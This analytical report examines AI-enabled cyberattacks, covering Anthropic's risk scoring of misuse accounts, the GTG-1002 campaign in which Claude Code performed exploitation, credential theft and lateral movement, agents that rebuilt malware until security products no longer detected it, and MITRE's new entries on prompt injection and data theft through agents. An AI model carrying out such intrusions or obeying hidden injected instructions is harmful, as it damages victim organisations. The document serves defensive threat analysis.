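The mix of techniques changed slightly during the year. Account Discovery (T1087), the search for user accounts inside a network, rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Phishing fell by 8.6%, and Develop Capabilities (T1587), the parent technique of malware development, fell by 12%. These changes all point towards more use of Claude after the break-in. The median number of techniques stayed at 16.

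### How ARiES scores an account

Guru and colleagues called their risk score the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It runs from 0 to 100 and adds up three parts:

- **Threat (0–35)** covers the clarity of the person's intent, technical skill, efforts to avoid detection and signals from threat intelligence.
- **Vulnerability (0–35)** covers how far the model could enable the requested harm and how risky the interface is. Claude Code and the programming interface get the most points because they make it possible to automate actions. In security, "vulnerability" usually means a weakness in the victim's system, but here it refers to the model's contribution.
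- **Impact (0–30)** covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by automated classifiers and investigators.

Conventional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, since an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. An invented case shows why that would not suit Anthropic. Suppose someone tells Claude that he wants to extort money from a hospital and obtains working ransomware, but investigators find no victim. They give the account 25 points for threat, 27 for vulnerability and 0 for impact. The sum is 52, while the product is zero, the same as for a harmless account. (In practice the account might get some impact points for potential harm.)

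Adding therefore preserves a warning that multiplying would lose. The drawback, which Guru and colleagues acknowledged, is that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. A score of 52 could also belong to someone who had robbed a real hospital with only modest help from Claude.

### Why the count missed what was unusual about GTG-1002

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Across the whole dataset, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores.

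Skill made little difference to the number of techniques actors used. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports an average of about 16 techniques for the least skilled actors and 20 for the most skilled. Analysts can no longer safely treat a long list of techniques as a sign of a well-staffed group, because a model can supply much of the list.

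The count doesn't show how the techniques fit together. In one GTG-1002 intrusion, Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server to reach the victim's internal cloud systems. It collected keys and access tokens there and used them to move further in. ATT&CK has entries for these actions but had none for Claude's choice of what to try next, so Anthropic proposed new categories to MITRE.

Guru and colleagues attributed the score of 100 to this orchestration but did not show that it was the cause. GTG-1002 needed full marks for threat, vulnerability and impact to reach 100, and it was a state-sponsored group that had broken into government systems. A similar group that directed every step of the same intrusions itself might have scored nearly as high. It is clearer that the number of techniques does not explain the score.

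Anthropic's later cases also suggest that autonomy and harm should be assessed separately. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step. The report defines uplift as gains in speed, scale and depth, and describes GTG-1002's method as having spread to every class of actor Anthropic investigated. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they show that the method spread but not how common it is.

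One of them involved GTG-20006, a Russian espionage actor whose activity matched public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. In a technique count, this would probably appear as malware development and obfuscation, the same as a single request to Claude to disguise a program. But the difference matters a lot to defenders, because a new detection rule may now stop working much sooner.

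Another group, GTG-10007, consisted of Chinese-speaking operators whose intelligence gathering matched state priorities. They had agents search network appliances for flaws around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Skilled people can find such flaws too, so the agents probably gave the attackers a very useful gain in speed rather than a new kind of attack.

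### How much weight the numbers can bear

The 832 accounts are not a random sample of attackers, or even of the accounts that Anthropic banned. Someone who asked two vague questions was less likely to leave enough detail to map than someone who worked on malware for weeks, so the median of 16 techniques is probably higher than the median for all banned accounts. All the accounts come from one provider.

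Guru and colleagues anonymized the accounts and discussed only GTG-1002 as a state actor, so the 6.5% figure for lateral movement can't be taken as the share of state groups that use AI for it. That share could be higher, since spies often need to move quietly through a network for months, or lower, if state groups do that work on models they run themselves.

The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues took this as a sign that AI was helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but accepted that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic became better at finding dangerous accounts, the share would rise even if attackers behaved as before. The scoring could also have raised the share, because using Claude Code earns more vulnerability points than using a chatbot. Klein told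 CyberScoop that attackers were copying and pasting from chatbot conversations in March 2025 and later moved to Claude Code.

Claude graded technical skill from each person's prompts and use of tools. It could underrate an expert who asked simple questions to save time, or overrate a novice who pasted in someone else's code. Such errors seem to have little effect on the ranking of accounts, which hardly changed when the researchers removed skill from the score (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean no change).

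Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole dataset, and Guru and colleagues called lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor. But the link may partly reflect how the accounts were scored, because investigators who see someone moving through a victim's network will naturally judge the potential impact to be greater.

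Most importantly for uplift, the study has no comparison group. It did not measure what the people behind these 832 accounts could have done without Claude, or with a search engine and free hacking tools. Guru and colleagues sometimes wrote as if a high score meant high uplift, but an expert who uses Claude to save ten minutes during a serious intrusion could outscore a beginner who could not have written any malware without it.

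### What Verizon drew from the data

Anthropic gave the telecommunications company Verizon 11 months of the data for its annual study of security breaches, published in May 2026, before Anthropic's own analysis. The security blogger jcmunera put the number of actors at 793 in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives a median of 15 techniques per actor, with some using 40 or 50. TechTarget reported this as attackers using AI "across 15 ATT&CK techniques", which mistakes the median per actor for the total across all actors.

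According to jcmunera, less than 1% of the 793 actors, or fewer than eight people or groups, were rated high or critical risk. If Anthropic used the same risk levels in June, nearly all the accounts behind the rise to 56.1% were medium risk. The increase would then be mostly a move from low to medium risk, which is less alarming than "medium or higher" might suggest.

Verizon also tested how unusual the techniques were. For each observation of AI-assisted malware, it counted the known malware programs that already performed the same function. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect was "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". CGTN (2026) noted Verizon's warning that rapid progress in AI might make this assessment obsolete.

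This is good evidence that few of these attackers were getting new kinds of malware from Claude. It doesn't show whether they gained speed or skill, because a technique that 55 programs already use may still be too hard for a particular person. The test also would not have picked out GTG-1002, which mostly used standard security tools but combined them in an unusual way.

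## What MITRE added to ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE covered the same subject as Microsoft's labels but did not adopt their names. Between March 2024 and October 2026, it added entries on AI to ATT&CK, first for attackers who use AI as a tool and later for attacks on the victim's AI. Anthropic has asked MITRE to also add categories for attacks that a model runs largely by itself.

### How a behaviour earns an entry

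MITRE wants evidence that attackers use a behaviour before giving it an ID, but it makes an exception for published offensive research. SCYTHE, which sells attack-simulation software, is therefore slightly too strict when it tells its customers that ATT&CK adds techniques from observed operations and not from speculation.

Seven of Microsoft's eleven labels came with a recorded use, but few pass the design paper's other test, that a new technique should differ from existing ones for attackers or defenders. If MITRE had added "LLM-enhanced phishing" beside Phishing (T1566), an analyst investigating a break-in usually couldn't tell from the email and server logs whether a model had drafted the text, and would have to guess between the two IDs. MITRE would also need to add an LLM version of every other technique that a model might help with.

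### Entries for AI as the attacker's tool

MITRE moved quickly at first, creating the sub-technique Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) less than four weeks after Microsoft's post. The entry covers obtaining generative AI tools, and its description mentions reconnaissance, basic scripts, social engineering and payloads as uses for them. Microsoft had a separate label for each of these uses. A single entry avoids the overlaps between those labels but gives much less detail, since it shows only that a group had an AI tool and not how the group used it. By definition, the ID would apply to all 832 accounts in Anthropic's dataset.

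Two years later, MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) added some of the missing detail. This technique, T1682, covers attackers who ask a public AI service about a target's staff, its technology and the business relationships that might provide a believable pretext. MITRE released it under the Reconnaissance tactic in version 19 of ATT&CK (v19) on 28 April 2026.

MITRE lists two procedures under T1682. One records that Kimsuky used LLMs to identify think tanks, government organisations and experts to target with phishing emails, and cites Microsoft's February 2024 post. Microsoft had labelled the same activity "LLM-informed reconnaissance". MITRE's Kimsuky page also lists it under T1591, so anyone counting entries could count the same activity twice. The other procedure records that APT42, the Iranian group, used LLMs to look for official email addresses and research potential business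 partners.

T1682 fits poorly with the principle that ATT&CK describes behaviour and not tools, because it differs from searching the web only in the tool used. The best defence of the entry is that the tool changes what the target can see. Browsing a company's website may leave a trace in its server logs, but asking a chatbot about the company probably won't.

Generate Content (T1683), also new in v19, follows the principle more closely. According to *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the technique covers material that attackers write themselves, commission or produce with AI. Written Content (T1683.001) includes phishing lures, fake job postings and translations into a target's language. Audio-Visual Content (T1683.002) includes synthetic voices and video altered during a live call. Malicious code belongs under Develop Capabilities.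 The drawback is that an analyst who sees T1683 in a report cannot tell whether AI was involved.

### Campaigns and malware

ATT&CK also has entries for campaigns and software, which can describe AI use in prose. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) lists two entries from v19: C0062 for the GTG-1002 campaign, and S9035 for LAMEHUG, the APT28 malware that queries a model for its commands.

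The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* contains the text of the GTG-1002 entry. MITRE calls the actor "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's attribution to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE is less careful about the results, writing that the operators had Claude Code perform exploitation, lateral movement and data theft "at approximately 30 entities", although Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. A reader who relied on the entry alone could easily conclude that all of these entities were breached.

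Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, added a campaign that MITRE describes as an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. This is very probably the operation described in Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*. That operation hit nine federal, state and municipal agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, and the attackers also tried to take over a local water utility. Researchers at Gambit Security found that the attackers had used Claude Code and an OpenAI model to automate reconnaissance, adapt exploits, collect credentials and gain higher privileges. The actor was previously unknown, so the case adds to the evidence on AI-assisted intrusions but not on state groups.

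### Entries for AI as the target

MITRE wrote that ATT&CK v20 contained both "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". The additions include prompt injection and the theft of information through AI agents, according to the Japanese news report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026).

Prompt injection targets the victim's AI, and ATLAS has an older entry for it, *LLM Prompt Injection*. An attacker might hide instructions in an email that an office assistant program will read. MITRE had already mentioned this in v19, in a technique about invisible text characters, which can hide instructions from a human reader but not from the model. Theft through an agent probably works similarly, with the intruder getting the victim's own agent to send the data out.

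The new techniques should not be added to the records of Microsoft's five groups, but they make the boundary between the two catalogues less clear, since prompt injection now appears in both. Listing it in both is reasonable if companies connect AI assistants to the email and files that intruders have long wanted.

### Converting the 2024 labels

The table gives the nearest current ATT&CK entry for each of Microsoft's eleven labels, again without their "LLM" prefixes. "MITRE" in the last column means the entry draws on Microsoft's post for this use. The other matches are the author's reading of the two sets of definitions.

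| Label from 2024 | Nearest current entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Query Public AI Services (T1682) | MITRE |
| Scripting techniques | Develop Capabilities (T1587) | Author's reading |
| Development | Malware (T1587.001) | Author's reading |
| Social engineering | Written Content (T1683.001) | Author's reading |
| Vulnerability research | Vulnerabilities (T1588.006) | Author's reading |
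| Payload crafting | Malware (T1587.001) | Author's reading |
| Anomaly detection evasion | A technique under Stealth (TA0005) or Defense Impairment (TA0112) | Author's reading |
| Security feature bypass | Depends on the feature; for two-factor codes, Multi-Factor Authentication Interception (T1111) | Author's reading |
| Resource development | The tactic of the same name (TA0042) | Author's reading |
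| Operational command techniques | Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007), unless there is evidence that the group ran the commands | Author's reading |
| Technical translation and explanation | Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) | Author's reading |

Anomaly detection evasion is the hardest to map to ATT&CK. Crimson Sandstorm asked for help with code that would evade detection and also asked how to disable antivirus software. ATT&CK now lists hiding from a security product and disabling it under different tactics, so an analyst would have to go back to the individual requests to map them.

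The conversion also can't be reversed, because a list of groups recorded under T1683.001 would include those that write their own phishing emails as well as those that used a model. An analyst can show that a group used a model by recording T1588.007 alongside the ID for the behaviour.

### What a victim can see

MITRE lists no specific countermeasure for T1682 and writes that preventive controls cannot easily stop the behaviour, which happens outside the organisation's defences. MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) points defenders to related stages of the attack, such as Initial Access.

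When Kimsuky researches a think tank through a chatbot, the first sign the think tank sees is probably the phishing email. It can block the email and look for others like it, but it will not learn how the group chose which staff to target. SCYTHE describes the 697 detection strategies for company networks in v19 as a catalogue of specific ways to catch threats, but one of them only advises defenders to look for activity other than the chatbot research.

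Reports of T1682 will therefore come mainly from companies that run AI services or investigate the accounts on them. The two current procedures come from Microsoft and Google. If the number of groups under T1682 rises next year, it could be because AI companies are disclosing more, rather than because attackers are using the technique more.

### What went into ATLAS

Recent additions to ATLAS stay within its scope, which is attacks on AI systems. Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, worked with MITRE on the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques for attacks on agents.

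The additions MITRE had listed by October 2025 include stealing credentials from an agent's configuration, finding out which tools an agent can use, and taking data from the databases that an AI service retrieves information from. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". These techniques all involve the victim's agents, so they would not describe the GTG-1002 campaign, which depended throughout on the attackers' own agents.

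The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has also prepared exercises in which defenders imitate attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Microsoft had offered its labels for "ATT&CK or ATLAS", and MITRE's additions have largely settled which framework they belong in. MITRE put chatbot-assisted hacking of the kind in the 2024 profiles into ATT&CK and continued to use ATLAS for attacks on AI.

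### The dispute over orchestration

Guru and colleagues mapped all 13,873 of their observations to ATT&CK, but argued that it omits the behaviours that make the most dangerous actors dangerous. In June 2026 they named several behaviours that have no ATT&CK ID, including orchestrating a whole attack, deciding where to go next during an intrusion, and executing without human intervention. They asked for "cross-cutting categories" for behaviour that links techniques, and reported that Anthropic was discussing this with MITRE.

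The case against starts from the same principle that kept "LLM-enhanced" techniques out. D3 Security summarises MITRE's approach in v19 as tracking "the behavior, not the tool". Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) agrees, adding that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. On this view, an agent that steals a password and logs in to a second server has used two techniques that ATT&CK already includes.

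CISA has since taken a similar position. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) describes CISA's December guide to agent-based attack frameworks, which followed numerous incidents at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA wrote that the frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" that attackers use, but let them work faster, reach more organisations and try more routes. It recommends long-standing measures, with several layers of defence so that one failure does not let an intruder through.

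CISA is probably right about tactics and techniques, but less clearly right about procedures. Italy's cybersecurity agency described a system in which one agent assigned tasks and checked the results while five others did the work, from gathering information to keeping access. The system compromised large numbers of machines within hours and sometimes wrote new malicious code on the spot. Working this way is surely a different procedure from one person typing commands, even if every command falls under an existing ID.

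Anthropic's list also has a weakness, because it includes autonomous target selection even though a person chose each target in the GTG-1002 campaign. MITRE would need another case before it could treat autonomous target selection as observed behaviour.

Orchestration is also hard to fit into ATT&CK, because ATT&CK sorts techniques by stage and orchestration runs through all the stages. MITRE could instead add a field to each campaign entry recording how much of the work people directed. Analysts could then compare GTG-1002 with an ordinary intrusion without MITRE having to create a second version of every technique. Filling in the field would require evidence that victims seldom have, but MITRE accepted the same limitation for T1682.

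Version 20 came out four months after Anthropic's request. It has the same 15 tactics as v19, and neither MITRE's summary of the main changes nor 三村's account mentions a category for orchestration. For now, the GTG-1002 campaign entry describes the method in a sentence about splitting attacks into separate tasks for agents, so software that compares lists of technique IDs will miss it.

### How new versions break old counts

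Anthropic mapped its accounts to ATT&CK v18, which MITRE had released in October 2025. By the time Anthropic published the results in June 2026, v19 had replaced it. According to MITRE, the biggest change was splitting Defense Evasion, the most common tactic in Anthropic's data, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Stealth covers hiding among normal activity, and Defense Impairment covers disabling or damaging security tools.

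D3 Security explains that Stealth kept the old tactic's ID, TA0005, while Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112. A chart that tracks TA0005 over time may therefore show a fall in April 2026 even if attackers' behavior didn't change. MITRE also retired Impair Defenses (T1562), merging it and two of its sub-techniques into Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) and giving the remaining sub-techniques new IDs.

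Anthropic's figure for Defense Evasion can't be divided exactly between the new tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, because many accounts used techniques from both. Defense Evasion appeared in 84.4% of accounts. Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027), now under Stealth, appeared in 64.7%, and Impair Defenses, whose contents are now under Defense Impairment, appeared in 54.9%. Since both techniques belonged to Defense Evasion, at least 35.2% of accounts (64.7 + 54.9 − 84.4), or about 293, must have used both and would count towards each new tactic. The published figures give a minimum of 64.7% for Stealth and 54.9% for Defense Impairment, but exact shares require the data for each account.

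Moving to v19 might also raise or lower the median of 16 techniques per account, without any change in what people did. Someone with both of the merged sub-techniques has one technique for them under v19, instead of two under v18. People who asked Claude to research a target could gain T1682, which is new in v19.

MITRE has published a conversion file for the Defense Evasion split, which handles simple ID changes well. More conversions will be needed, because MITRE normally releases a new version twice a year, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Published Projects* says that work tied to one release soon goes out of date. Security products can also force users to adopt a new version. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* says customers can no longer assign a custom detection rule to a technique from v18 or earlier. A company that wants to compare its own alerts with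 Anthropic's percentages will have to convert one set first.
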